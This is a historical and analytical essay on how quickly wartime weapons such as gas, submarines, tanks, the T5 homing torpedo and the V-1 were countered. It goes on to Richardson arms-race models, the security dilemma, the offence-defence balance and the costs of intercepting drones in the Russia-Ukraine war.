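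Gas caused perhaps 1.3 million casualties, of whom about 90,000 died, but it decided no campaign. Both sides went on using it even against troops with good masks, partly because a masked soldier sees badly and tires quickly. Like the British order of January 1916 for escorts in formation, the mask saved lives but reduced the work the army could do.

### Submarines, convoys and radar

Submarines had spread before the First World War, and in 1914 Britain had more of them than Germany. Their use against merchant ships surprised the British. A German submarine first sank one on 20 October 1914, off Norway. On 1 February 1917 Germany began sinking ships around Britain without warning, and in April its submarines destroyed about 860,000 tons of shipping, the most in any month of the war.

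The British Admiralty had resisted convoys, partly because it thought it had too few escorts and partly because it expected a group of ships to be an easier target. A trial convoy left Gibraltar on 10 May 1917, and by December monthly shipping losses were less than half of April's. Convoys worked largely because they made ships harder to find. From a submarine's low vantage point, thirty ships sailing together are hardly easier to spot than one, so most submarine crews saw nothing. A crew that did find a convoy could usually attack only briefly before the escorts arrived. Navies had used convoys for centuries, but, like formation flying, they were adopted late because they tied up scarce escorts and senior officers doubted them.

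In the Second World War, German submarines attacked convoys in groups called wolf packs, usually on the surface at night, where the escorts' sonar was of little use. *The Impact of German Technology*, a history of the Canadian navy's part, describes almost continuous convoy battles from July 1942 to May 1943. According to Proceedings' *50 Years Ago U-Boat Peril Overcome*, the balance first visibly shifted towards the escorts at Convoy ONS-5, a group of 42 mostly worn-out merchant ships that left the English Channel with seven escorts on 22 April 1943. Germany lost about 40 submarines in May, and on 24 May Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the packs from the North Atlantic.

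Aircraft with radar did much of the damage. A submarine of the period had to surface to recharge its batteries, and crews preferred to do that in the dark. In June 1942 British aircraft began hunting them at night with radar on a wavelength of about 1.5 metres and a searchlight for the last moments of the approach. By the autumn many German submarines carried Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar pulses. Metox could detect the radar from farther away than the radar could detect the submarine, because a pulse only had to reach the receiver but had to travel out and back to be of use to the aircraft. Crews had time to dive, and British sightings fell.

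In March 1943 the aircraft came back with radar on a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect, so submarines again came under attack without warning. The German navy began fitting Naxos, a receiver that could detect the new radar, in the autumn, about seven months later.

That delay shows that captured equipment helps only if the people suffering the losses connect it with the cause, even though Germany had a working gun in 1915 just 74 days after Roland Garros came down with his armoured propeller. A British bomber carrying a 10-centimetre radar crashed near Rotterdam on 2 February 1943, so German engineers had a specimen before British aircraft began hunting submarines with one. But the navy did not connect the radar with its losses. It came to suspect that faint emissions from Metox were giving the submarines away, and that summer it told crews to switch the receivers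 off.

### Tanks, 1916 to 1918

Britain first sent tanks into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916. It had 49 for the attack, and about a third broke down or got stuck before they reached their starting points. France, which had its own tank programme, followed in April 1917. Germany had the most reason to copy the tank but mostly chose not to. It built only about 20 of its own model, the A7V, which first fought on 21 March 1918, 18 months after the Somme. The German army fielded more captured British tanks than German-built ones.

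German infantry relied on countermeasures instead. They already had armour-piercing rifle bullets, made to pierce the steel shields that protected snipers, and these could also go through the sides of early tanks. The Germans confirmed this after capturing two tanks at Bullecourt on 11 April 1917, and then issued the bullets widely. By June Britain was using a model with thicker armour that usually stopped the bullets. In 1918 Germany introduced a 13-millimetre anti-tank rifle. Ordinary field guns firing straight at the tanks were probably more dangerous than either the bullets or the new rifle.

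At Amiens on 8 August 1918 the British attacked with more than 400 fighting tanks. Gunfire, breakdowns and crew exhaustion cut the number fit for action to about 145 the next day and six by 12 August. The tanks still helped win one of the biggest advances of the war.

Germany's decision looks poor in hindsight, but steel, engines and skilled workers were short, and submarines and aircraft needed them too. Countering tanks with existing guns cost far less than building a tank industry. The same reasoning did not apply to aircraft, because ground guns could harass observers but not keep them away.

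### A torpedo that steered towards noise

An ordinary torpedo ran straight, so the submarine's crew had to predict where the target would be when the torpedo arrived. The German T5 had hydrophones (underwater microphones) in its nose. It left the submarine on a gyroscope-controlled course, and once a ship's propellers were loud enough, its rudder turned it towards the side with the louder sound. If it missed, it circled for another pass.

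The T5's guidance could not distinguish a warship from any other source of noise. German engineers had to stop the hydrophones from controlling the rudder for roughly the first 500 metres, partly so that the torpedo would not home in on the submarine that had fired it. In terms of the four steps of an attack, a person chose to fire at a ship or convoy, and the torpedo then struck whatever was noisiest.

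Germany had begun serious experiments with homing torpedoes in 1936, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The T4 was meant for merchant ships, and the later, faster T5 was meant for their escorts. Submarine crews rarely hit escorts with ordinary torpedoes, because escorts were small, fast and often heading straight at the submarine. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a United States Navy analysis written soon after the war, explains that these advantages disappeared against a homing torpedo because a faster ship was louder and so easier to find, and a shot from dead ahead was as good as one from the side.

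By early 1943 Allied intelligence services had learned that Germany had a homing torpedo in production, and the work on countermeasures became urgent. The Allies already had most of a solution. The British and American navies set off mines that responded to sound by towing a pair of parallel steel bars, which clattered together in the flow of water and made far more noise than a ship. An American version for use against torpedoes was in production by July 1943. Planners had expected the torpedo to be used against merchant ships until prisoners told them that it was meant for escorts.

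German submarines first used the T5 in strength on 20–22 September 1943, against the westbound convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. They sank three escorts and six merchant ships and damaged a fourth escort beyond repair, but their commanders reported sinking twelve escorts. According to Family Heritage's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*, Dönitz took these results as evidence that attacks on convoys were feasible again, though this turned out to be the last major convoy battle on the northern Atlantic routes.

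The Allies responded within days. The British Admiralty sent out a review of the weapon and advice on tactics on 23 September. Canadian engineers began experimenting with a noisemaker made of pipes on 21 September and tested it at sea the next day, and days later the navy was distributing 400 sets, according to Legion Magazine, a Canadian military history magazine. By the end of the year, Allied escorts could tow one or two noisemakers about 200 yards astern.

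Sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles. A noisemaker 12 decibels louder than the ship produces four times the sound pressure, so the ship is louder only where the torpedo is more than four times as far from the noisemaker as from the propellers. With the noisemaker 200 yards astern, that region extends 40 yards behind the propellers (160 yards from the noisemaker) and a little farther ahead of them. Outside it, the torpedo turns towards the noisemaker. The American analysts calculated about 50 yards using a fuller method.

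That calculation assumes that the torpedo could detect sound equally well from every direction, and the Allies did not know whether it could. If its hydrophones barely detected sound from behind, a torpedo that overtook the noisemaker would lose it and pick up the ship ahead. The British therefore towed two noisemakers side by side, so that the torpedo could still detect one after passing the other. This equipment, called Foxer, was cumbersome and unpopular with crews. The Americans judged that one noisemaker was enough. In August 1944 they measured T5s from a captured submarine, U-505, and found that the hydrophones were far less sensitive to the rear than they had assumed when they chose a single noisemaker, which the analysts called an "unpleasant surprise".

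The single noisemaker worked anyway, though partly by luck, and the Allies countered the weapon with it for a year. In October 1944 the Americans watched 20 homing runs by the captured torpedoes, and their latest noisemaker gave good protection. The torpedoes swung so widely from side to side on the approach that they never passed straight over it. Analysts found out only after the war that the sharp, hammering peaks of the noise had upset the torpedo's electronics, which then needed a much bigger difference between left and right before they would move the rudder.

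Nobody knows how many ships the noisemakers saved, because a torpedo that missed usually left no record. By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had identified 51 probable T5 hits, 32 of them on escorts and other anti-submarine ships. Of those 32, seven were towing a noisemaker and 22 probably had no countermeasure in use. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how often ships towed one. Germany expended about 640 T5s, by NavWeaps' count, so roughly one in twelve hit a ship. Duds and bad aim account for some of the rest.

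Even so, the T5 remained a nuisance. It caused 40 per cent of all torpedo hits on anti-submarine ships between September 1943 and the German surrender, but only 44 per cent of those hits sank the ship, compared with 84 per cent for other torpedoes. Most T5 hits were near the stern, where crews could often contain the damage. The noisemaker also limited the towing ship's manoeuvres, interfered with its sonar and alerted the submarine to its approach. Germany developed a successor, the T11, which was less easily drawn to the decoys.

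The Allies had their own homing torpedo, which aircraft had been dropping on submerged German submarines since May 1943, four months before the T5's debut. The Allies kept it secret, and Germany fielded no counter comparable to Foxer.

### The V-1 flying bomb and its forerunner

The first pilotless bombs were built nearly 30 years before Germany made them work. Kenneth Werrell's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (1985) describes two American projects of the First World War. The navy's "flying bomb", built with the gyroscope maker Elmer Sperry, made its first successful flight without a pilot on 6 March 1918, covering 1,000 yards. A team under the engineer Charles Kettering developed the army's, a small biplane covered in muslin and brown paper. A cash-register counter added up the turns of a small propeller, and at a preset number it cut the engine and folded the wings. On 4 October 1918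 the biplane flew for 45 minutes in wide circles and crashed in Ohio, about 20 miles from where it had started. The war ended five weeks later, and neither weapon saw combat.

The V-1 used the same basic scheme, with a jet engine. A gyroscope and a compass held its course, a barometric device held its height, and a small propeller measured the distance flown and then put the bomb into a dive. It crossed the English coast at about 340 miles an hour. It could not find a target and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The first four reached England on 13 June 1944.

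As with the homing torpedo, the defenders had started early. British analysts recognised the V-1 in aerial photographs in November 1943, and by January they had a plan to defend against it with fighters, guns and balloons. Between December and June, Allied forces dropped 36,200 tons of bombs on the launch sites and lost 154 aircraft and 771 crew. None of the bombed sites fired a V-1, but the Germans had built smaller sites that were easier to hide, and Werrell judges the bombing expensive and ineffective.

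At first the guns did badly. The V-1 flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for the light guns and too low for crews to turn the heavy guns by hand fast enough to follow it. The army had placed its radar sets in hollows to protect them from German jamming, which never came, and the hills blocked their view. Fighters chased flying bombs into the gunners' area, and some bombs that the guns hit fell on London. Of the 1,192 flying bombs brought down by sunrise on 13 July, fighters had destroyed 883.

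That afternoon Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, ordered all the guns to the south coast and gave guns and fighters separate zones. Geoffrey Ambler, a wool manufacturer serving as an air force staff officer, had proposed the idea to him that morning. Alexander finds in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* that the archives support this account, although the army's anti-aircraft commander and a government minister later suggested otherwise. Some 23,000 people moved, and the heavy guns were in action by dawn on 17 July. On the coast the radar had a clear view, and the gunners could use proximity fuzes, which set off a shell near its target and were too dangerous to fire over towns.

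Hill admitted in his official despatch, which The Gazette printed in 1948, that the defences as a whole stopped a smaller share of bombs in the first week after the move than in the week before it, because the fighters' results fell by more than the guns' improved. Before the move, the guns destroyed ten per cent of the flying bombs they fired at. Over the next seven weeks, according to Alexander, they destroyed 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 per cent in successive weeks. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached England, the defences brought down 90, and four reached London. The table draws on *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the British official history.

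| Period | Launched at Britain | Seen by the defences | Destroyed by fighters | Destroyed by guns | Share of those seen that were destroyed | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June–15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 925 | 261 | 42% | 1,270 |
| 16 July–5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 847 | 1,199 | 59% | 1,070 |
| 16 September 1944–14 January 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 72 | 332 | 63% | 66 |
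| 3–29 March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 4 | 87 | 73% | 13 |

The figures in the last column fell partly because almost all the V-1s of the third period were launched from aircraft over the North Sea and were wildly inaccurate, and many never got far enough for anyone to see them.

It is impossible to say how much of the guns' improvement came from moving them, because new American radar sets, guns with powered controls and proximity fuzes all arrived in quantity during the same weeks, and the crews were getting practice. Alexander reports that a powered gun needed 100 to 150 shells per bomb, compared with 600 with the older fuzes and radars. The defence of Antwerp supports the case for the guns as a whole, since the Allies used no fighters there and guns and balloons still destroyed 64 per cent of the V-1s that threatened the port.

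The V-1 was also unusually easy to learn to hit. It flew at a constant course, speed and height from fixed ramps towards London, so the defenders could mass their guns along a narrow path. The Germans could attack from other directions by launching V-1s from aircraft, but they used this to get round the defences only once, against Manchester in December 1944. By then Germany was short of aircraft and fuel, and had few ways left to adapt. Allied troops had already ended the main attack by capturing the launch areas in northern France at the start of September 1944.

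A wartime British study compared the costs of the V-1 campaign, setting Germany's spending at 1. Damage and lost production cost Britain and its allies 1.46, bombing the launch sites and factories 1.88, fighters 0.30, and guns and balloons 0.16. Excluding damage and lost production, the Allies spent about 2.3 times as much as Germany, four-fifths of it on bombing. The fighters, guns and balloons that stopped V-1s in flight together cost less than half of what Germany spent. The estimate of German costs is uncertain, and Werrell thinks that counting the campaign on the continent would have slightly improved the comparison for the Allies. He also points out that the Allies could afford the expense and Germany could not. The flying bombs killed 6,184 civilians in Britain.

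### Weapons that break the pattern

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. The United States used two in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Eight decades after the first use, nine states have them. The physics has been public for most of that time, but the fissile material is very expensive to make, and other governments put heavy pressure on states that try.

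No state has found a dependable defence against them either. The interceptors the United States keeps against a small missile attack have hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests, which testers planned in advance. Nuclear-armed states rely on the threat of retaliation, which does not make the weapon any less effective. Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in the Second World War but never used it, probably in part because it feared retaliation in kind.

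Some conventional weapons are never countered during the war in which they appear. Germany's V-2 rocket, which first hit London in September 1944, fell faster than sound. According to Skylighters, a site on the history of anti-aircraft units, the defenders of Antwerp had no defence against it and could work only on stopping the V-1. V-2s killed 2,754 people in Britain, and the attacks stopped when Allied armies pushed the launchers out of range.

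Other weapons failed without any enemy countermeasure. In 1918 the head of the American army's Signal Corps compared Kettering's flying bomb with the invention of gunpowder, and the officer in charge foresaw building up to 100,000 of them at about $400 to $500 each. In tests in Florida in 1919, 10 of 14 flights failed, and the army dropped the project the next year. The navy, whose pilotless aircraft crashed or flew in circles, gave up in 1922. The builders had not learned to launch an unpiloted aircraft reliably or keep it stable in the air.

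The American copy of the V-1 worked better but also came to nothing. In July 1944 Britain shipped about 2,500 pounds of V-1 wreckage to the United States, and engineers completed a copy within three weeks. The army air forces then ordered tens of thousands. Studies soon showed that the programme would cost $1.5 billion, cut the production of shells and bombs, and take up a quarter of the Allies' shipping to Europe. Production stopped in September 1945 after about 1,385 had been built, none of which were used in combat. Engineers copied the weapon in weeks, but building a working force equipped with it would have taken well over a year. This fits the distinction in Horowitz's theory between a weapon's cost and the organisation needed to use it.

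### How the intervals compare

The table measures from first effective use, as for the aircraft of 1914 to 1918.

| Weapon | First effective use | Opponent's own version | First working countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | April 1915 | 5 months | Days (cloth pads); about a year (box respirator) |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | 11 months | None complete by the armistice |
| Submarine against merchant ships | October 1914 | Opponents already had submarines | 31 months (convoys), or 3 months after unrestricted attacks began |
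| Aircraft with 1.5-metre radar and searchlight | June 1942 | Not relevant | 2 to 3 months (Metox) |
| Aircraft with 10-centimetre radar | March 1943 | Not relevant | About 7 months (Naxos) |
| Tank | September 1916 | 18 months | 7 months (armour-piercing bullets) |
| Homing torpedo | September 1943 | Allies already had one | Days (first decoys); about 3 months (most escorts) |
| V-1 | June 1944 | About 7 weeks, never used | Fighters at once; about 2 months for guns to stop half their targets |
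| V-2 | September 1944 | None during the war | None |
| Nuclear weapons | August 1945 | 4 years | None dependable |

When a counter came, it usually came within a year, as it did for aircraft. Only chlorine, the tank and the V-1 have a time for both a copy and a counter. In all three cases a first counter arrived before the copy, and the gap was widest for the tank. But a good gas mask, and guns that could stop half the V-1s, took longer to arrive than a copy of the weapon did. Aircraft differed in that their best counter was another aircraft. The quickest counters used things that armies and navies already owned, such as field guns, minesweeping gear and cloth. The two self-steering weapons, the homing torpedo and the V-1, were countered sooner than most, but in both cases the Allies had advance warning and more factories than their opponent, and the weapon always behaved the same way.

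Histories cover a biased sample of weapons. They concentrate on weapons that mattered and rarely give a chapter to one that was defeated in its first week or never flew. The flying bombs of 1918 are remembered largely because cruise missiles came later. Counting the forgotten weapons that an enemy countered at once would shorten the intervals in the table, and counting those that nobody copied or countered would make the cycle of copying and countering look less common. The record of countermeasures is also skewed, as it is for the air war. Histories cover Foxer, but they give at most a sentence to most of the gadgets that American engineers tried in the autumn of 1943. A fair test would start from a list of every weapon that armies paid for in a given period, including the failures, and nobody appears to have compiled one for these wars.

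## Theoretical models of arms races and countermeasures

The histories show how long counters took to arrive, but not why some rivalries settle down while others keep growing. Historians cannot rerun 1915 to see what would have happened if Britain had been less afraid. In a model, a researcher can change one quantity and hold the others constant, but the model leaves out most of what armies do.

### Richardson's equations

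Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised the best-known model of an arms race. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give it in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the arms of two countries, say Arland and Borland, measured as spending or as a stock of weapons.
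- dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those arms grow or shrink, here per year.
- k is how strongly Arland reacts to Borland's arms, and l is how strongly Borland reacts to Arland's.
- a and b are how strongly the burden of its own arms holds each country back.
- g and h are the hostility each country feels whatever the other owns. A negative value means goodwill.

Arland stops changing its arms when ax = ky + g, where x and y are Arland's and Borland's arms levels, a is Arland's restraint, k is its fear of Borland, and g is its fixed grievance. If Borland permanently adds one unit, Arland's resting level rises by k/a. Borland, whose restraint is b and whose fear of Arland is l, then adds l/b units for each of Arland's new ones, which comes to kl/ab units. If that fraction is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the increases add up to a finite total. If it is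 above 1, each round is larger. The race settles only when ab > kl, meaning that the two countries' restraint outweighs their fear of each other.

Algebra gives the same condition. Any departure from the resting point grows or shrinks at two rates, the solutions λ of λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both rates are real numbers that add up to −(a + b), which is always negative, and multiply to ab − kl. Both are therefore negative, and disturbances die away, exactly when ab > kl. In that case, Arland's resting level is (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), and Borland's is (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

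When g = h = 1 and a = b = 0.4, the outcome depends on k and l. If k = l = 0.2, then kl is 0.04, which is less than ab (0.16), and each country's arms settle at 0.6/0.12 = 5 units. Starting from zero, each country has about 3.2 units after five years and 4.3 after ten. If k = l = 0.5, then kl is 0.25, which exceeds ab, and arms grow without limit. Each country has about 17 units after ten years, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty. In this case the formula for the resting level gives −10, an impossible quantity of arms.

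With goodwill (g = h = −1), the balance point in the second case is +10. The countries race without limit if both start above it and disarm completely if both start below it.

Richardson compared his equations with the combined defence spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increase in spending rose almost linearly with the total, as the equations require if both sides react alike. But he had only four data points, which many other models would also fit.

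Faria and Martynyuk study what happens when governments are slow to react both to their rival and to their own costs. Their formula puts the longest safe delay in the first case above at about 2.6 years, a third of what an earlier analysis had claimed. With a longer delay, any small difference between the two countries grows into widening swings, with each country ahead in turn. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time "peace is impossible", but this goes well beyond their equations, which describe armaments and not wars. The instability also requires a delayed reaction to costs, because if only the reaction to the rival is late, ab > kl guarantees stability however long the delay.

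The model's biggest omission is quality, because it treats every unit of x as equally valuable, both now and in later years. Suppose Borland's jamming makes four-fifths of Arland's drones useless. If x counts working drones, it drops sharply, and Borland's equation predicts that it will slow its own buildup. In practice, Borland would expect a jam-resistant replacement and hurry to prepare for it. The equations also leave out some countermeasures entirely. For example, the British order of January 1916 to fly in formation added no aircraft, but it reduced how much observation the Flying Corps could do.

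Russia's recent drones show the same gap. According to *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), an explainer from the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, Russia received its first jet-powered long-range drone in early 2025, in response to Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. It flew at 300–350 kilometres an hour, about twice as fast as the propeller-driven version, but carried a smaller warhead. Estimates suggest that the jet models cost several times as much as the propeller-driven ones. If Russia switched its whole drone budget to jets, it would launch fewer drones for the same money. It would then appear to be disarming if measured by drone numbers, with no change in spending, even though Ukraine's defences had become less effective.

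Richardson also assumed that governments act out of habit. The countries in his model do not bargain, look ahead, run out of money or deal with a third country. He knew the model left these things out, and offered the equations as a description of what would happen if people did not stop to think.

### Races in numbers and races in quality

In 1958, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that arms races over the number of weapons are more likely to end in war than races over their quality. In his account, a race in numbers takes a growing share of each country's income every year, until one side gives up, the two reach an agreement, or one of them decides to fight while it still can. In a race in quality, a government can scrap old weapons as it buys new ones, so the burden grows more slowly. Each new weapon also gives the side that is behind a new chance to catch up.

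Samuel Huntington distinguished races in weapon quality from races in numbers, using thirteen arms races since 1840 as evidence, but a real race can involve both. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made every older battleship obsolete, including its own large fleet. That improvement in quality let Germany compete on nearly equal terms, and the two countries then raced in numbers of dreadnoughts.

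Software may blur the distinction further. In 1916 a pilot with an outclassed aircraft needed a new one. If better machine guidance runs on the drones an army already owns, the army can improve its whole stock with a software update, which makes buying early less risky. This depends on how often a countermeasure forces an army to fit a new sensor or engine, as Ukraine's interceptors forced Russia to do with its drones.

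### Why defensive steps alarm a rival

Richardson's k and l measure fear but do not explain it. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz explained it with what he called the security dilemma. With no authority above them, states have to arm for their own safety, and their neighbours cannot be sure that safety is the only purpose. Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in 1978, writing that much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure.

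Suppose, for example, that Arland buys interceptor drones purely to protect its cities. Borland had been relying on its ability to retaliate, which the interceptors weaken, so it builds more attack drones. Arland sees the new drones and concludes that it was right to worry.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) discusses the political scientist Charles Glaser's question of why a state should mind making its rival less secure, since a weaker rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's reaction, which can leave the first state no safer than before, make both states poorer, and lead to a more brutal kind of war. Scharre's example is Germany's interest in poison gas, which grew partly out of fear of French work on it. The result was more suffering on both sides and no lasting advantage for either.

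Jervis thought that the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Small drones meet the second condition because an interceptor drone and an attack drone can share motors, cameras, guidance software and a factory. An inspector who counted Arland's interceptors would therefore learn little about what Arland could build next month.

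Scholars also disagree about whether visibly defensive weapons would reassure rivals. Defensive realists think a state can sometimes infer a rival's intentions from the forces it chooses to build, but offensive realists reply that an aggressor has a strong incentive to fake a defensive posture (Blagden 2021, *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*).

Autonomy also creates a dilemma about speed. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its rivals let machines decide alone and those machines turned out to be faster, even if their decisions were bad. Scharre compares this with high-frequency trading, where firms automated to keep up with one another and prices sometimes collapsed within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when that happens, but countries at war have no regulator that can halt the fighting.

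### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of troops and tanks to beat $1 million of defenders, the ratio is 3 and defenders have the advantage.

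Critics object that nobody can measure the offense-defense balance before a war. European general staffs in 1914 expected attacks to succeed quickly, and their armies spent four years in trenches. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that military planners have to predict the results of battles anyway, and that estimating the balance requires the same skill. This is a fair point, but planners in 1914 had that skill and still misjudged how the war would go. The balance is hardest to estimate for new weapons. British guns improved so quickly against the V-1 in the summer of 1944 that an estimate of the balance between the two would have been badly out of date before anyone could use it in a budget.

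*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, disputes most theorists' assumption that easier attack makes the world worse. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to deter each other. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence then requires many arms and the wars that still happen are big. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This last result may not apply to drones, because it depends on one side winning quickly, and drones can bombard cities for years without taking any ground.

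Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between offense and defense can change when adversaries buy more of the same weapons. They question the assumption, which both sides of the measurement dispute tend to share, that this balance is a fixed property of an era's technology.

Their simplest case is an invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly across ten crossing points. The attacker concentrates its forces, but each point has room for at most one unit of attacking troops, and they need a two-to-one advantage to break through. The table shows how much of the attacking force gets through when both sides have the same total force.

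| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At first, larger armies help the attacker, who can hit thin spots harder. Then the defender runs out of thin spots, and the attacker, who cannot squeeze any more troops into one place, gets nothing through. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of hackers and defenders who search for the same software flaws. They name four conditions that together produce it:

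- the attack fails wherever the defender has done as much as it usefully can;
- at lower spending, the attacker can find gaps;
- an attack that fails everywhere fails as a whole;
- with enough spending, the defender can close every gap.

### A mass drone attack

The first three conditions fit drones well. An interceptor that hits a drone ends that drone's attack, a thin defence has gaps, and an attack does little damage if every drone is stopped. However, a defender may never be able to close every gap.

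Garfinkel and Dafoe think a ship's missile defenses would probably not remain as effective if attacker and defender increased their forces in the same proportion. They use a standard formula for the expected number of hits, Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors shared evenly among them, P is the chance that an interceptor stops its target, and Q is the chance that a missile nobody stops will hit. If P is 0.8 and Q is 1, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors score two hits on average, while 1,000 against 1,000 score 200, which may be far more than the ship can survive.

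The defender can still hold the 1,000 drones to about two hits, but it needs four interceptors for each drone. Its defence must grow four-hundredfold to offset a hundredfold increase in the attack.

That sum assumes that the defender launches every interceptor at once. If crews can see which drones survived and launch again only at those, they need 1,000 interceptors for the first round, then about 200, 40 and 8, or 1,248 in all, for the same result. Missiles are less suited to this than interceptor drones that can wait in the air, share information and switch targets if theirs is already down. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, "but far from certain", that very large defensive swarms would eventually win.

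Jet-powered drones leave defenders less time to fire in successive rounds. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes twelve minutes to cross a defended belt 30 kilometres deep, while one flying at 300 takes six. Even if the faster drone is no harder to hit on each attempt, it is more likely to get through if the defender gets fewer attempts.

Larger targets also need more defenders. In the invasion model, five defending units can close ten crossing points, but closing a hundred takes fifty. A navy could fill the air around one ship with defences long before a country could do the same for every substation in its power grid. Larger drone attacks may therefore already be meeting stronger defences at a few compact sites while still becoming more effective against a whole country.

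The model also covers only a single round of fighting, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect but do not show that adding more rounds would not change the pattern. It assumes that interceptors fail independently, although a new kind of jamming could make all of them fail together. And if guns or other weapons that cover a whole area stop most of the drones, comparing the number of drones on each side is the wrong calculation.

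### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio, the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, is a cruder tool, but armies actually use it. It needs three prices.

The attacking drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. Analysts have estimated its price at $20,000 to $80,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the more commonly cited $50,000. Phenomenal World (2026), an online journal of political economy, notes that the usual range is unscientific and that one widely cited figure is based on one analyst's inspection of a captured drone.

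Interceptor drones are cheaper. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the cheapest models. *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian business news site Delo.ua, gives a price of about $2,500 for the widely used Sting.

A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate cited in El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*. A recent US Army contract works out to about $5 million per missile, including related equipment. The AIM-120, which Ukraine's NASAMS air-defence batteries can fire, costs about $1.03 million.

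The table divides the defender's cost by $35,000. The middle column assumes that half the shots miss. The last column also adds $4,000 per drone destroyed for radars, crews and upkeep, a figure from an example by Delo.ua.

| Defender's weapon | Every shot hits | Two shots per hit | Two shots, plus radars and crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, $2,500 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AIM-120, $1.03 million | 29 | 59 | 59 |
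| Patriot, $4 million | 114 | 229 | 229 |

Allowing for misses doubles every cost ratio. The cost of radars and crews matters only for the interceptor drone, where it nearly doubles the total again. The $4,000 assumed for them is certainly too low for a Patriot battery, but even a much larger sum would be small compared with the price of two missiles. The Shahed's price is uncertain, but anywhere between $20,000 and $80,000, the interceptor drone costs less than the Shahed and a single Patriot missile costs at least 50 times as much as the Shahed.

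Miss rates can also change which of two cheap weapons costs less per hit. Delo.ua compares interceptor drones at $10,000, about the price of a faster type built to catch jet drones, with small guided missiles at $20,000, the price ceiling Ukraine has set for two designs still in development. If both weapons need two shots per hit, each hit costs $24,000 with drones and $44,000 with missiles, including radars and crews. But if a hit takes three drones or one missile, the missile is cheaper.

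Attacking weapons also miss, so CSIS calculated Russia's cost per target struck. It was roughly $350,000 for Shahed drones, with about one in ten getting through, and about $1 million for the most cost-effective Russian missile.

The same approach gives a rough test of whether the jet drone is worth its price. According to the Ukrainian general staff, defenders stopped 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds and 66 per cent of jets in October 2026. A jet was therefore about three times as likely to get through, so it is the better buy only if it costs less than about three times as much, or roughly $108,000. Meduza reports that it costs "several times" as much as an ordinary Shahed, which is close to that limit and possibly above it. Russia may still gain, because the jets force Ukraine to buy interceptors that cost four times as much as the Sting. The general staff is a party to the war, and a drone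 that it failed to stop did not necessarily hit anything.

*Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. The figures come from a charity that raises money for drones, but the prices above support a similarly wide range.

Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a drone leaves out the value of the drone's target. In *The Indispensable Interceptor*, an essay for the Modern War Institute, the American air-defence officer Peter Mitchell argues that the interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. A $4 million missile costs far more than a drone but far less than the $2.5 billion destroyer it might protect. Mitchell accepts that firing Patriots at $500 drones is unsustainable, but he worries that governments will apply the same reasoning to ballistic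 missiles, which no cheap weapon can stop.

A calculation illustrates his point. If a Patriot has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise certainly hit, firing is worthwhile when the target is worth more than about $4.4 million. If the drone has only a one-in-ten chance of hitting, the target must be worth $44 million. Delo.ua gives the example of a factory owner who would suffer $2 million of damage from a strike. An extra layer of defence that cuts the chance of a hit from 20 to 15 per cent saves $100,000 per attack on average and is worth buying for anything less.

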